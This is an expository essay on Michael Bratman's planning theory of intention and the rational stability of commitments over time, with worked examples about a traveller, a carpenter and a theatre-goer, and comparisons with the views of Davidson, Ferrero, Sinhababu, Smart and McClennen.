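# The planning theory of intention and the stability of commitments over time

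## What intentions and plans are, and when the question of keeping them arises

The planning theory of intention belongs to the philosophy of action, which asks what it is to act and to act for reasons. According to the theory, an intention to do something later is part of a plan, and intentions differ from other states of mind in their role in planning. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, developed the theory in papers in the early 1980s and then at length in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He held that intentions are fairly stable, in that a person who has decided what to do does not normally reconsider every time the question crosses her mind. Philosophers, logicians, computer scientists and psychologists have since studied how stable intentions should be.

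### Intending, wanting and predicting

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives the example of a traveller who is away for the weekend and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Suppose it is still Thursday and he has done nothing about the journey. What sort of mental state is he in?

The traveller presumably wants to fly home, at least in the broad sense in which people want whatever they set out to do, but he may also want to stay on. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes a man who would like to play basketball today and would like to finish his paper today, and who knows that he cannot do both. He can have both desires without being irrational, but he would be irrational if he intended to do both. A person may also never act on a desire. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Intending* (1978), remarks that he wants to go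 to London next week but does not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more. The traveller's desires, however strong, did not settle whether he would fly home, and his intention does.

The intention also differs from a prediction. A colleague might predict that the traveller will be on the plane because he has always gone home on Sundays. That is evidence that he will fly, but the traveller's own reasons for intending to fly are of another kind. Davidson's example is a sailor who intends to reef the mainsail (take in part of it) because a squall is coming, it would be a shame to capsize, and reefing will prevent that. None of these is in itself a reason to believe that he will reef. Davidson also thought that a person can intend to do something he doubts he will manage. For example, someone who presses hard on the page to make ten legible carbon copies may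 have no confidence that the tenth will be legible.

Not everyone accepts this last step. Gilbert Harman held that, to a first approximation, whoever intends to do something thinks that he will do it. A review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates Harman's point with a man who says that his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery, which is a joke because nobody can plan that. The planning theory can leave the matter open. It requires a person's intentions to fit with his beliefs, which rules out projects he thinks are impossible but not those he merely doubts will succeed.

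### The belief-desire account and the "interim report"

Philosophers before Bratman mostly began with intentional action and then turned to the state of mind behind it. In a 1963 paper, Davidson proposed that an action is intentional if a suitable desire and belief cause it in the right way. Ferrero's *Intention*, a survey of Davidson's views, gives the example of someone who flips a switch because she wants light in the room and believes that the switch will turn it on. On this account, saying that she acts "with the intention of" lighting the room describes her action by its cause and does not name a further state of mind. Ferrero thinks the account has the merit of connecting an action's justification to its causal explanation without appealing to mysterious acts of will. Other philosophers, including Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland, extended the reduction to the state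 of intending, holding that an intention consists only of certain desires and beliefs.

Davidson himself came to think that intentions about the future were the weak point of his account. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a plank. There is then no action for a desire and a belief to explain, yet the intention is clearly a state of the person. Davidson called this "pure intending" and saw that the same kind of intention must also be present when people do act. A person writing the word "action" who has reached the first letter intends to write the "c" in a moment, and her attitude to the rest of the word is hard to distinguish from the one she had before she picked up the pen.

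Davidson's new proposal was that an intention is a kind of judgement. Someone who wants something sweet judges that eating it would be desirable in so far as it is sweet, but it may still be poisonous and so not worth eating. By contrast, an intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action of a certain sort is desirable, given everything the agent now believes about how things will be. For example, a man who intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow assumes that he will wake up hungry. This assumption is not part of what he intends, but he would not have the intention without it.

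Davidson concluded from this that an intention for the future is "like an interim report". It records what seems desirable on present information, and it need not resemble a resolve or a commitment. If the agent's view of the situation turns out to be wrong, he has in general no reason to act as he intended. On this view, the traveller who learns something new on Sunday has an out-of-date report, and the fact that he once adopted it gives him no reason to act on it.

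In 1985 Bratman objected to Davidson's account of intention with a case of ties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out. Two evening flights may be equally good. If intending to take one of them means judging it better than the other, the traveller cannot rationally choose either. If it means only judging it no worse, he intends to take both, since he judges this of each, though he knows he can be on only one. Bratman thought Davidson had attended to the thinking that leads up to an intention and neglected what the intention does afterwards, in further planning and in coordinating one person's activities with those of others. The tie is harder to answer than this diagnosis, about which the encyclopedia's entry leaves some room for doubt. A judgement about what one ought to do can also serve as a premise for working out means, and memory alone may carry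 it forward for a while.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose monograph *Intention* shaped the field, took intentional action as the basic case. Bratman started instead with future-directed intention, a settled commitment now to do something later. One modest reason was linguistic. A woman who is already starting her car would hardly say that she intends to start it, so talk of intending seems to apply to future actions. His main reason was that people constantly settle things in advance, and a theory that starts with the moment of action tends to leave out why they do so. He defined this kind of intention by its roles. It controls conduct when the time comes, the person who has it is disposed to keep it without reconsidering it, and she reasons from it to further decisions.

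Bratman called his case against the belief-desire account indirect because he described what intentions do and left the reader to judge whether desires and beliefs could do the same. Some defenders of the account, which reduces intentions to desires and beliefs, have replied that the right combination of the two can. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani thinks this dispute matters little to designers of artificial agents, since they would need to treat intentions and mere desires separately whichever side is right.

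### Partial plans and the two demands on them

On Thursday, most of the traveller's plan for Sunday is still undecided. He has fixed the day and the flight, but not when he will leave the hotel or how he will get to the airport. Such a partial plan is a set of linked intentions that settles some things and leaves means, details or timing for later. ("Plan" here means the state of mind of having a plan, not a document.) Cariani distinguishes two kinds of gap. Someone who is to cook for a family over a weekend intends to buy cheese for the pasta, but not a particular number of grams. He also intends to shop before he cooks, but has not settled the order in which he will put things in the trolley. Different people's plans can also be linked. The traveller's wife, for example, has arranged to meet him when he lands.

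Two demands govern how a person may fill such gaps. One is consistency, which requires that the agent could carry out all of his intentions together if his beliefs are true. Bratman distinguishes this strong form of consistency from a weak form, which requires only that the intentions fit into one internally consistent plan. A traveller's intentions to take a limousine and to see a friend are consistent in the weak sense, but not in the strong sense if he believes that the limousine leaves while he will be with the friend.

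The demand for consistency applies to intentions, not to everything a person tries to do. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and there is a reward for hitting either, but the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. The player knows this and sensibly tries for both. If trying to hit a target always meant intending to hit it, she would be irrational, because she would have two intentions that she knew to be incompatible. She is not irrational, so Bratman concludes that she does not intend to hit each of them, and that a person can do something intentionally without having intended precisely that. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that Bratman then needs a second, intention-like state to describe the player's attitude to each target. Alternatively, one could say that she does intend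 to hit both, and that consistency is a demand that good reasons can outweigh. On either view, she has not settled on one target in the way the traveller has settled on his flight.

The other demand is means-end coherence, which requires the agent to fill in the plan with the necessary means by the time he needs them. The traveller does not violate it if, on Thursday, he has no idea how he will get to the airport. But if he still has no idea at the last moment for leaving the hotel, and still intends to fly, his plan is incoherent. On a reading that Bratman later adopted from John Broome, the demand forbids the combination of intending the end, believing that one must now intend the means, and not intending the means. The traveller can therefore satisfy it by giving up the flight as well as by finding transport.

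Together the two demands allow a prior intention to shape later deliberation. Means-end coherence requires the traveller, who intends to fly, to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He therefore considers ways of getting there and leaves aside most of the other things he could do on a Sunday. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so consistency rules it out before he has compared its price or comfort with anything else. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them in the ordinary way, by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

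In this deliberation, the plan to meet the friend determines which considerations get weighed. It is not itself weighed against them, so even a very cheap limousine could not outweigh it. Bratman calls the reasons that plans provide in this way "framework reasons" and holds that their force ultimately depends on how well the whole practice of planning serves what people rationally want.

### Stability, reconsideration and revision

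Planning would be of little use if intentions did not lead to action. A traveller who plans to take a cab at six, and sees that it is six, will normally at least try to take one. Planning would also be of little use if he reconsidered all his plans for Sunday whenever he thought of the airport.

Stability is an intention's resistance to reconsideration once it has been formed. Bratman treats not reconsidering as the default. If nothing relevant has changed in what the traveller believes or wants, he does not go back over the decision, and some of this resistance remains even when he learns something new. Davidson's remark fits the first part of this view, because a report stands as long as nothing in it has changed, but it does not fit the second, which Bratman bases on people's limited time for deliberation and their need to coordinate. "Stability" refers both to a tendency that intentions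 have and to a standard for having them well. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) lists stability over time among the norms of rational planning, along with consistency and means-end coherence.

Reconsidering an intention is different from revising it. Cariani imagines someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical, when a favourite artist announces a show near Washington. Reconsideration is reopening the question that the intention had settled, in this case whether to go to New York. The person may think it through and still choose the musical. Revision is changing the intention and adjusting the rest of the plan so that it fits together again. If the person chooses the concert, they must also drop the New York hotel booking, which no longer serves any purpose. Here a new option prompts reconsideration, but news that the theatre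 had postponed the musical or a waning taste for musicals could also do so.

A person can hold steadily to an end while changing nearly everything she does to achieve it. If it rains and the traveller takes a cab instead of the bus he had planned to take, he has changed his means but kept his intention to fly. Bratman regards such adjustment as characteristic of having an intention. Someone who intends to hit a target, for example, will adjust her aim when she learns where it is.

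An agent is rigid when he resists reopening an intention more than his own ends and information warrant. Suppose the traveller knows that his wife would be happier if he came on Monday, that the airline will change the ticket without charge, and that he would enjoy the extra day. If he still flies on Sunday because Sunday was the plan, he is being stubborn, and Bratman explicitly says that reasonable stability does not extend to stubbornness. Another traveller who also refuses to reopen the question may be right to do so, so an observer needs to know what each wanted and knew before calling either of them rigid. Some philosophers also worry that people with settled intentions may become insensitive to changing moral reasons, which is a fault by a standard other than the agent's own ends.

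### The question of keeping a plan

Other cases are harder to judge than the free ticket. Suppose that on Sunday afternoon the traveller hears of a later flight that is somewhat cheaper and less crowded. He can still take the one he planned. If he reconsidered the whole plan, including his wife's arrangements and Monday morning, he would switch, and that would be sensible. But he doesn't reconsider, and at six he gets into the cab.

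On Davidson's picture, it is hard to see how he could have acted reasonably, since his present information favours the other flight. Bratman thinks he may well have. He holds that it is often reasonable to act on a prior intention that one would reasonably have abandoned on reconsidering it, and he treats this as central to the idea that intentions commit people to action. The general question is when an agent should act on an intention that it would have dropped had it reconsidered. This question does not arise for someone who would have reached the same decision again, because his reasons still support the plan. Someone who does reconsider, concludes that he should switch and then takes the old flight out of inertia shows weakness of will, which is a separate problem.

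Philosophers have approached the question of when to keep an intention by asking what agents with limited time need and what rationality requires. They have tested their answers on puzzle cases, such as one in which a billionaire offers a fortune for merely intending to drink a toxin. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) use formal logic to try to state more exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Designers of computer programs need a rule for reconsidering plans that takes less computation than deliberation itself. Simulations can measure how much commitment benefits an agent in a given environment, and experiments can show when people in fact hold on to a goal or let it go. More recently, researchers have begun to test language-model agents, programs that run a language model in a loop with tools, on tasks long enough for a plan to go out of date.

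## Why agents with limited time need settled plans

A person who never decided anything in advance could still act for good reasons. When Sunday evening came, she would consider what she wanted and believed, and do whatever seemed best. Bratman argues that people still form intentions about the future because they have limited time to deliberate and because they need to coordinate, both with other people and with themselves at later times.

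### Limited deliberation

Deliberation takes time and attention, and people often have little of either when they must act. A driver who reaches a motorway junction at speed cannot start comparing routes there. To take the better road for good reasons, she must have compared them earlier. Deciding in advance lets her reason while she has time and attention to spare, then act on her decision at the junction.

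At the junction, the driver may no longer remember why she chose the northern route, and she doesn't need to. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, calls such an intention a "summary". It stands in for the conclusion of earlier reasoning, and by default she assumes it is well founded without revisiting the grounds. Beliefs work the same way, since people rely on the date of an appointment without recalling how they learned it. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy, and the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010), Ferrero describes decisions about the future as dividing a person's deliberation between earlier and later times. He thinks a decision gives the person an "exclusionary" reason, a reason to set other considerations aside, though strong enough grounds can defeat it.

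Deciding in advance saves time only if the agent normally leaves the question closed. A driver who chooses her route at home but reconsiders it at a junction has to do the thinking she had tried to finish before leaving. Checking whether an earlier conclusion was correct usually means deliberating again, so an agent who checked every conclusion before relying on it would save no time. An agent with limited time therefore does better with intentions that it normally does not reopen. The argument does not support never reopening them, because the earlier reasoning may have rested on false information.

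### Coordination

Bratman points out that someone who knows her friend rarely reconsiders lunch plans will be more willing to make them with him and will go further out of her way to keep them. If he cancels whenever something slightly better turns up, his friends will stop inviting him, even if each cancellation, taken alone, was sensible and took him no time to think about. Bratman therefore expects social pressure to push people towards more stable habits.

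Something similar holds within one person's life. Writing a book requires early sacrifices that make sense only if the author finishes it. If she knows that almost any new consideration would lead her to reopen the decision, she has little reason to give up her evenings now. Knowing that she usually sticks to her decisions helps her justify the sacrifice to herself. In *Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman traces organisation both over time and between people to a single capacity for planning.

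### Two projects and eight days

Some projects are worth nothing until they are complete. Suppose a carpenter has eight working days before she must leave her workshop. One customer wants a table and another wants a bookcase. Each piece takes six days, and each customer will pay the same amount on delivery, so she has time to make only one. If she works on the table until it is done, she finishes it on the sixth day. If she alternates daily between the two, she ends with four days' work on each and delivers neither.

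The example also shows how closely the carpenter must keep to one project. To deliver the table, she must work on it for six of her eight days, which leaves two for anything else. In general, an agent with *T* days and a project that takes *n* days can spend at most *T* − *n* days elsewhere. Keeping to one project matters here because time is short and only finished work pays. With twelve days, she could alternate as she liked and finish both pieces. If her customers paid by the day, she would lose no income by alternating, however little time she had.

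She can also fail without ever changing her mind. Suppose she spends a quarter of each day reconsidering the choice, and always decides to stick with the table. In eight days she gets exactly six days' work done, and finishes just in time. If she spends a third of each day reconsidering, she gets only five and a third days' work done and does not finish. Reconsidering a plan therefore takes time in addition to any time lost by changing it. These figures are invented, and it takes simulations to measure how much commitment helps in a given environment.

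### How other plans come to depend on an intention

By the third morning, besides cutting wood, the carpenter has probably borrowed a van for the delivery, arranged for a friend to help carry the table, and told the other customer to look elsewhere. Bratman says that intentions become "enmeshed" in a person's other plans in this way. By then, a person has usually worked out some of how to do what they intend and adjusted their other plans to fit. If the carpenter reopens the question, she has to check whether each alternative fits those plans too, and work out how to carry it out. She also risks upsetting arrangements that other people have made.

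Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* illustrates the norm of stability with Anna, who wakes up with toothache, plans to see a dentist and orders a taxi. Under this norm, having ordered the taxi counts in favour of going. But if the options are otherwise equally good and Anna sticks to her plan only because of what she has already spent on it, she commits what Ferrero identifies as the sunk-cost fallacy. The taxi gives her a reason to go only if cancelling it would bring further expense or trouble. Likewise, the carpenter should ignore the money she has spent on wood that she cannot return, but she should take into account that the table now needs only four more days and the bookcase still needs six.

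Such ties take time to form, so they cannot explain why an intention should be stable in its first few minutes, before anything depends on it. At that stage, the reasons for stability are that reconsidering takes time and effort, and that it is valuable to be someone whose decisions usually last.

### Would an unlimited agent need stable intentions?

If people need stable intentions because their time for thought is limited, an agent without that limit might not need them. Ferrero considers what Bratman calls "frictionless deliberators", agents who can deliberate instantly with full information and whose values do not change. They are not all-powerful, so they still have to pursue some goals in stages. At each stage, such an agent must believe that she will go on approving of the project until it is complete. But she doesn't need to hold on to a decision, because she can work out afresh at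 any moment what she should do, even if she has forgotten what she intended yesterday.

Ferrero had argued earlier, in *What good is a diachronic will?* (2008), that the capacity to settle one's future conduct is valuable because it makes activities with a new temporal structure possible. He contrasted this with the views that the capacity helps people satisfy their preferences and that it serves their desire to understand themselves. The frictionless agents still engage in activities that take planning over time, but they do not need to keep questions closed.

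The carpenter's case supports him. Suppose she can think instantly, accurately and without effort, and cares only about getting paid. She could alternate between the table and the bookcase for five days, starting with the table, without losing any pay. On the sixth morning, with three days left, she would have done three days' work on the table and two on the bookcase. She would see that she could now finish only the table, and she would finish it on the last evening. A carpenter who cannot keep track of the whole schedule can get the same pay by sticking to the table from the start.

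Coordination with other people is less easy to dispense with. Two friends want to have lunch together at one of two cafés. Both think the first café is better, but each would rather be at the second with the other than at the first alone. Each knows all this and knows that the other will do what is best for himself or herself. Each should still go wherever the other goes, and so far neither has a basis for predicting where that is. Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, argues that this kind of shared knowledge is not enough for coordination. If the players first choose the best intention and then the best act, he argues, they reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone. (An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody would gain by departing alone.)

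If Weirich is right, even ideal reasoners have a use for intentions. However, his argument concerns single-stage games, so it does not show that they need to keep an intention for a week. An agent with unlimited capacity to deliberate who had arranged to meet a friend for lunch next Friday could reconsider as often as she liked and would usually still go, because her friend would be there. But suppose the friend must first make a large effort, such as travelling across the country, and the agent might by then prefer to be elsewhere. The friend would want to know that the agent will not work out again what suits her best. So even an agent who can deliberate without limit still has some reason to be reliable.

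Ties between options are another possible reason for needing settled plans. Bratman observed that people occasionally settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. If neither of two options is better, deliberation cannot find a better one, so even an agent with no limits has to pick. The choice often breaks the tie, as when a traveller picks one of two equally good flights and then books a car to meet it. If the tie remains, Ferrero sees nothing irrational in switching, since the agent still intends something for which she has adequate grounds. Constant switching would waste effort, but Ferrero thinks this supports only a general policy against it. Bratman calls such switching "brute shuffling" and thinks it threatens a person's ability to govern her own life over time. This disagreement is part of the dispute over whether stability is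 a requirement of reason in its own right.

Switching between options the agent cannot compare can do more harm. Imagine a woman who has offers from a law firm and a village school and cannot rank them. A slightly lower salary at the firm would not make the school the better option. She accepts the firm's offer, leaves it for the school, and then returns to the firm, which now offers her a thousand pounds less. She never chose an option she thought worse than the one she was giving up, yet she ends up with less than she had at the start. Thinking faster would not have helped, because none of her comparisons was mistaken. Keeping to her first choice would have prevented the loss, but so would remembering the firm's first offer and refusing a worse version of it.

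### Is stability a by-product of scheduling?

In *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, a comment on Bratman, George Smith (1992) accepts that intentions rationally resist reconsideration but argues that this stability can be understood as a by-product of how a system schedules its cognitive tasks. Reopening a question is one task among many. On her second morning, for example, the carpenter has joints to measure and a timber merchant to telephone, so the question of whether she should have chosen the bookcase has to wait, and her intention stands in the meantime. Smith holds that this effect occurs in every actual system, because reasoning always takes time and resources. He also denies that people differ from artificial reasoners in being able to reflect on their own reasoning and override it, since some of the rules that govern practical reasoning cannot be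 overridden in this way.

Smith's explanation is simple, and it probably accounts for much of the stability that comes from limited deliberation. It applies less easily to someone who has nothing else to think about. Suppose a man with a free hour in an airport lounge has promised to meet a friend for lunch the next day. He has no other task to attend to, so scheduling gives him no reason to avoid reconsidering the lunch. If he reconsiders and cancels, his friend can rely on him less, even though the thinking took no time from anything else.

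Bratman's best reply is therefore to appeal to coordination. He agrees with the philosopher Edward McClennen that coordination can bring benefits beyond saving time and effort on decisions, and he judges people's habits of reconsideration partly by those benefits. One might add that a schedule needs a rule for ranking tasks. A rule that usually puts "reconsider the table" near the bottom has much the same effect as the habits Bratman describes.

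### Could desires and beliefs do the same work?

Defenders of the belief-desire account can agree that stability is useful in all the ways described so far, and still deny that it calls for a separate state of intention. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, makes the most detailed case. On his account, a person intends an outcome if three conditions hold. She desires the outcome. She believes that a certain situation will arise in which some behaviour of hers would make the outcome more likely. And if she believed the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would lead her to start the behaviour without further reasoning. The traveller of the previous section wants to be at home, believes that taking a cab at six will help, and will get into one when he sees it is six.

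This easily explains why intentions control conduct. It also explains why people reason from ends to means, because wanting something draws their attention to whatever might bring it about. Someone who wants to go to the library, for example, will notice the bus timetable.

Sinhababu explains the stability of intentions in two parts. First, people seldom reconsider an intention when nothing has changed. He thinks this hardly needs explaining, since they seldom reconsider their beliefs either. Second, people seldom form an intention that conflicts with one they already have, which he explains by their beliefs about what they will do. In his example, Mike believes at eight in the morning that at noon he will intend to go to the library and will be able to. Mike has no wish to go now, but he won't seriously plan to spend noon anywhere else. Similarly, someone who believes that he will not be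 Pope at noon cannot intend to issue a papal bull then.

Michael Ridge, another defender of the account, added a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu objects that because desires direct attention, such a desire would make people watch themselves anxiously for signs of deliberating, whereas they usually just stop. Ridge's view would also imply that someone who has nothing better to do, and does not mind deliberating further, has no intention at all. Sinhababu holds instead that stable intentions are made of stable desires. A hungry man's intention to eat three pies may not survive the first, because the pie weakens his desire, while a politician may pursue universal health care for years because her desire for it hardly changes. He thinks it is unclear how Bratman can explain such differences.

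A defender of the planning theory can reply that predicting one's own action does not settle a question as deciding does. A gambler may predict from his record that he will spend Friday evening at the casino. He can still decide to stay at home, perhaps because of the prediction. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft for the Aristotelian Society, argues that predicting and deciding differ irreducibly in the kinds of reasons they respond to. Sinhababu could say that the gambler's belief about Friday changes as he forms his new intention. But then his decision changed what he expected to do, and the earlier expectation did little to rule out that decision.

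The planning theorist can also point out that steady desires are not quite what coordination requires. The friend who travels to lunch relies on the other to come even if something more attractive turns up. Sinhababu can explain why the other does not reconsider if he never thinks about the alternative. But the comparison with belief is less helpful when he learns something new, because new information leads people to revise their beliefs. In *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, a commentary on Sinhababu's later book *Humean Nature*, King (2018) asks for a clearer account of how intention differs from practical reasoning.

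The case for stability requires only that something in the agent keep settled questions closed, whether that is a distinct state or a suitable arrangement of desires and beliefs, so it does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. Sinhababu offers his account as a description of human psychology and grants that artificial agents could have intentions of another kind.

### From general usefulness to a single case

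An agent who has stable intentions may do better over a lifetime but still do worse on a particular day by keeping one. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman acknowledges that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why the norms of planning have force in the particular case. Suppose that on the third morning the customer who wanted the bookcase offers the carpenter twice the price. She has spent two days on the table and has six left, so this is the last morning on which she could switch and still finish the bookcase. She still needs to know whether to reconsider building the table, even though she has good reason to be someone who does not reopen every decision.

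## When it is reasonable to reopen a plan

The carpenter has learned that she could now earn twice as much from the bookcase, which bears on her plan. Whether she should reconsider depends first on what kind of information this is. In Bratman's main example, someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert and learns something new on the way.

### Three kinds of new information

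Suppose a woman plans to see a play, then learns that the theatre has cancelled it. Bratman holds that nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe they cannot do, so she must reconsider, however inconvenient that is.

Other news gives her no reason to reconsider, because it normally only reinforces her decision to see the play instead of the concert. For example, she might hear that the leading actor is superb or that the concert hall is unheated.

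What Bratman calls "prima facie triggers" fall between these. They give some reason to reconsider but don't alone require it. At the box office, she may find that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected, which weakens her reasons for seeing the play, though she has enough money with her. She may hear that the piano concert is cheaper than she thought, which strengthens her reasons for going to it, or that a string quartet, an option she has never considered, is also playing that evening. In each case she can still do what she planned.

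### Three things that could happen if she reconsidered

She might reconsider and choose the play again. If the tickets cost only slightly more, she probably still has strong enough reasons to go, though she may now buy a cheaper seat. Bratman calls this a "wouldn't-change" case. Her intention is stable here only because her reasons are, and someone who thinks of intentions as interim reports could accept this.

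If reconsidering would lead her to change her plan, Bratman compares what she would gain from the change with the trouble of reconsidering. She might enjoy the quartet slightly more than the play, but to find out, she would have to check where it is playing, ask her companion, and work out whether they could still get to the restaurant they have booked. If this is more trouble than a slightly better evening is worth, Bratman calls hers a "would-change/not-worth-it" case. But if the quartet is her favourite and is playing next door, and the theatre will refund her tickets, the gain probably outweighs the trouble, making hers a "would-change/worth-it" case.

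The not-worth-it case shows how a prior intention can affect what it is reasonable to do. Suppose two women outside the theatre have the same tastes and information, but one decided last week to see the play and the other has no plans. The woman without plans has to choose something, so she compares the play with the quartet and picks the quartet. The woman with a plan can reasonably walk into the theatre without comparing them. But if she does compare them, she has already spent the time and effort, so she too should go to hear the quartet.

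An agent usually cannot be sure whether reconsidering a plan is worth the effort until she has already made that effort.

### Why Bratman judges habits

For example, suppose that a person meets a hundred triggers in a year and loses 4 units of whatever she cares about each time she reconsiders. In ten cases, reconsidering would lead her to a plan worth 20 units more than her old one, after subtracting any loss from switching. In the other ninety, she would keep her plan. She could adopt any of the following habits except the last, which would require perfect foresight.

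| Habit | Times she reconsiders | Better plans found | Gain | Cost | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always reconsider | 100 | 10 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconsider on a cheap cue | 20 | 8 | 160 | 80 | +80 |
| Reconsider only when it is worth it | 10 | 10 | 200 | 40 | +160 |

The cue could be as simple as whether the news involves a performer she loves. With it, she reconsiders twelve times for nothing and misses two of the ten better plans, but she still does much better than if she always or never reconsidered. If the burden of each reconsideration were below 0.5, she would do best to reconsider every time, and if it were above 8, she would do best never to reconsider.

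Stopping at each trigger to think about whether reconsidering would be worthwhile also takes time. If she lost 1 each time she did this, she would end the year with 60 instead of 80, even if she always got the answer right. Bratman says that anyone who regularly deliberated about whether to reconsider would get "hopelessly tangled up". He thinks people mostly rely on habits of reconsideration, a term he uses broadly for whatever settles the matter without deliberation, including what a person finds salient and how she detects problems. Cariani points out that any such mechanism must take less time and effort than deliberation to be useful, and must therefore be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude, since a perfect guide would make deliberation unnecessary.

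On one of the two occasions when the cue failed, the theatre-goer walked past a concert that she would have enjoyed far more, and stopping to think would have left her 16 better off. According to Bratman, she was not unreasonable, provided that her habit was a reasonable one. A habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of her rational desires exceeds an appropriate threshold. If she was also reasonable to form the intention, it is reasonable for her to keep it and act on it. On this two-tier view, we judge habits by their long-run results and a single case by whether it comes from a good habit. By the same standard, she was not unreasonable on the twelve occasions when she reconsidered for nothing.

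A more stubborn habit might bring her only 70 a year from her own choices and still be better than the cue, because the results also include the benefits of coordination.

Bratman does not say how high the threshold should be. If any positive result is enough, a habit that brings in 5 a year excuses all the opportunities it makes a person miss, even if she could easily have acquired a better habit. If the habit must be the best possible one, hardly anyone ever keeps a plan reasonably. The view is most plausible with a threshold between these two, perhaps at what a person could achieve with moderate care.

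The two-tier view also raises the question of which habit to judge. The theatre-goer's general habit may be good even if her tendency to ignore news about string quartets is bad. If the habit is described in enough detail, it applies only to this evening, and judging it is the same as judging the single case. The two-tier view therefore works only if habits are real dispositions whose scope depends on the person's psychology. Bratman seems to think of them this way, but then the verdict on any one evening depends on facts about her that may be hard to discover.

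### Smart's objection and Bratman's restriction

Moral philosophers had already found a problem with theories of this kind. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it conforms to a rule whose general acceptance has good consequences. Suppose this justifies the rule of keeping promises, but breaking a promise made to a dying man on a desert island would have the best consequences. The rule utilitarian says that one must still keep the promise. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". If good consequences are the only reason for having the rule, it is hard to see why someone should follow it when she can tell that breaking it would have better consequences.

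The same objection applies to habits. Suppose the theatre-goer has a good habit of not reopening her plans for the evening, but sees clearly that tonight she would do better to reopen them. If she keeps her plan out of respect for the habit, she defeats the purpose for which she values the habit. Bratman notes that the objection is aimed at what he calls reflective agents, who want a justification both for their habits and for each thing they do. He conjectures that the designer of a machine, who chooses its habits but does not have to live by them, may not face the problem.

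One possible reply to Smart is that any good habit includes an exception for obvious cases. Bratman assumed something close to this in 1987, but by 1992 he thought that a theory that judges habits by their results cannot guarantee it, because a habit without the exception might sometimes have better results. He therefore restricted the two-tier view itself. If it is obvious to an agent that changing her plan would be worth the trouble of reconsidering, she must reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement. As with the cancelled play, her habits do not determine whether she should reconsider, so she cannot be accused of worshipping them.

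By this standard, the carpenter must reconsider. The bookcase would bring twice the price and she still has just enough time to make it, so the offer is plainly worth a few minutes' thought. She may still decide to finish the table, perhaps because its buyer is relying on her or because six days would leave her no margin for error on the bookcase.

### Six views of stability

Bratman describes six positions, including his own. All of them accept that future-directed intentions exist, but they differ over what makes it reasonable to keep one.

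| View | What makes an intention reasonably stable | What the agent should do if a change is obviously worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Interim report | Only the continuing strength of her reasons for the act | Change the plan |
| 2. Interim report plus costs | Those reasons and the cost of reconsidering | Reconsider |
| 3. Restricted two-tier view, costs only | Habits that, as far as possible, lead her to reconsider when and only when it is worth the cost | Reconsider |
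| 4. Restricted two-tier view with coordination | Habits that do this and also help her to coordinate | Reconsider |
| 5. Unrestricted two-tier view | Any habit or policy with good enough long-run results | Keep the plan, if that is the policy |
| 6. Intrinsic stability | Something in the nature of intending itself | Bratman leaves this open |

Davidson's remarks suggest the first view, on which the theatre-goer has no reason to ignore the quartet once she has heard of it. On the second, she may ignore it if finding out more would be too much trouble. But this view treats her as if she weighed that trouble each time, which people seldom do, so she has no excuse when she misses something that was worth it. On the third view she can have an excuse, because that view takes habits into account. Bratman holds the fourth view, which also includes the benefits of coordination.

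Edward McClennen defended a version of the fifth view. The fourth and fifth views differ only if a good policy sometimes requires an agent to keep a plan that she would obviously do better to drop. McClennen thought that this happens in a version of the toxin case, where a person can win a fortune only if she will later stick to a plan to drink something that makes her ill. He argued that Bratman's appeal to coordination committed him to the view that she should stick to the plan. Bratman replied that it did so only without the restriction, and he credits McClennen's discussion with helping him see that he needed the restriction.

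Bratman associates the sixth view with Michael Robins, who identified intentions with normative commitments. Bratman suspects that this view has a "bootstrapping" problem, meaning that an agent could give herself a reason to do something foolish merely by intending to do it.

### How much weight "obviously" can bear

The restriction works only if an agent can recognise that a change is obviously worth considering before she has considered it, and often she can. The carpenter can see that the new offer deserves some thought without working out a schedule for the bookcase. Bratman adds that it may be obvious to someone that she should abandon a plan even if it is not yet obvious what she should do instead. The restriction also does not require her to search for obvious improvements, so her habits still save her that effort.

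What is obvious to a person, however, depends on what she notices, and Bratman counts noticing among the habits of reconsideration. A carpenter absorbed in cutting a joint may hear the offer, nod, and go on cutting. Nothing has become obvious to her, so the restriction does not apply, and Bratman can criticise her only if her habits of attention do badly in the long run. The restriction therefore helps with the agent Smart had in mind, who sees a better option and refuses to consider it, but not with an agent who fails to see the better option.

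An agent can be wrong about what seems obvious to her. The harm is limited because the restriction requires her only to reconsider, not to change her plan, so a mistaken impression wastes some time but leaves the plan in place. On the figures above, reconsidering loses her 4 and a better plan gains her 20, so reconsidering is worthwhile on average if her impression that a change would be an improvement is right more than one time in five.

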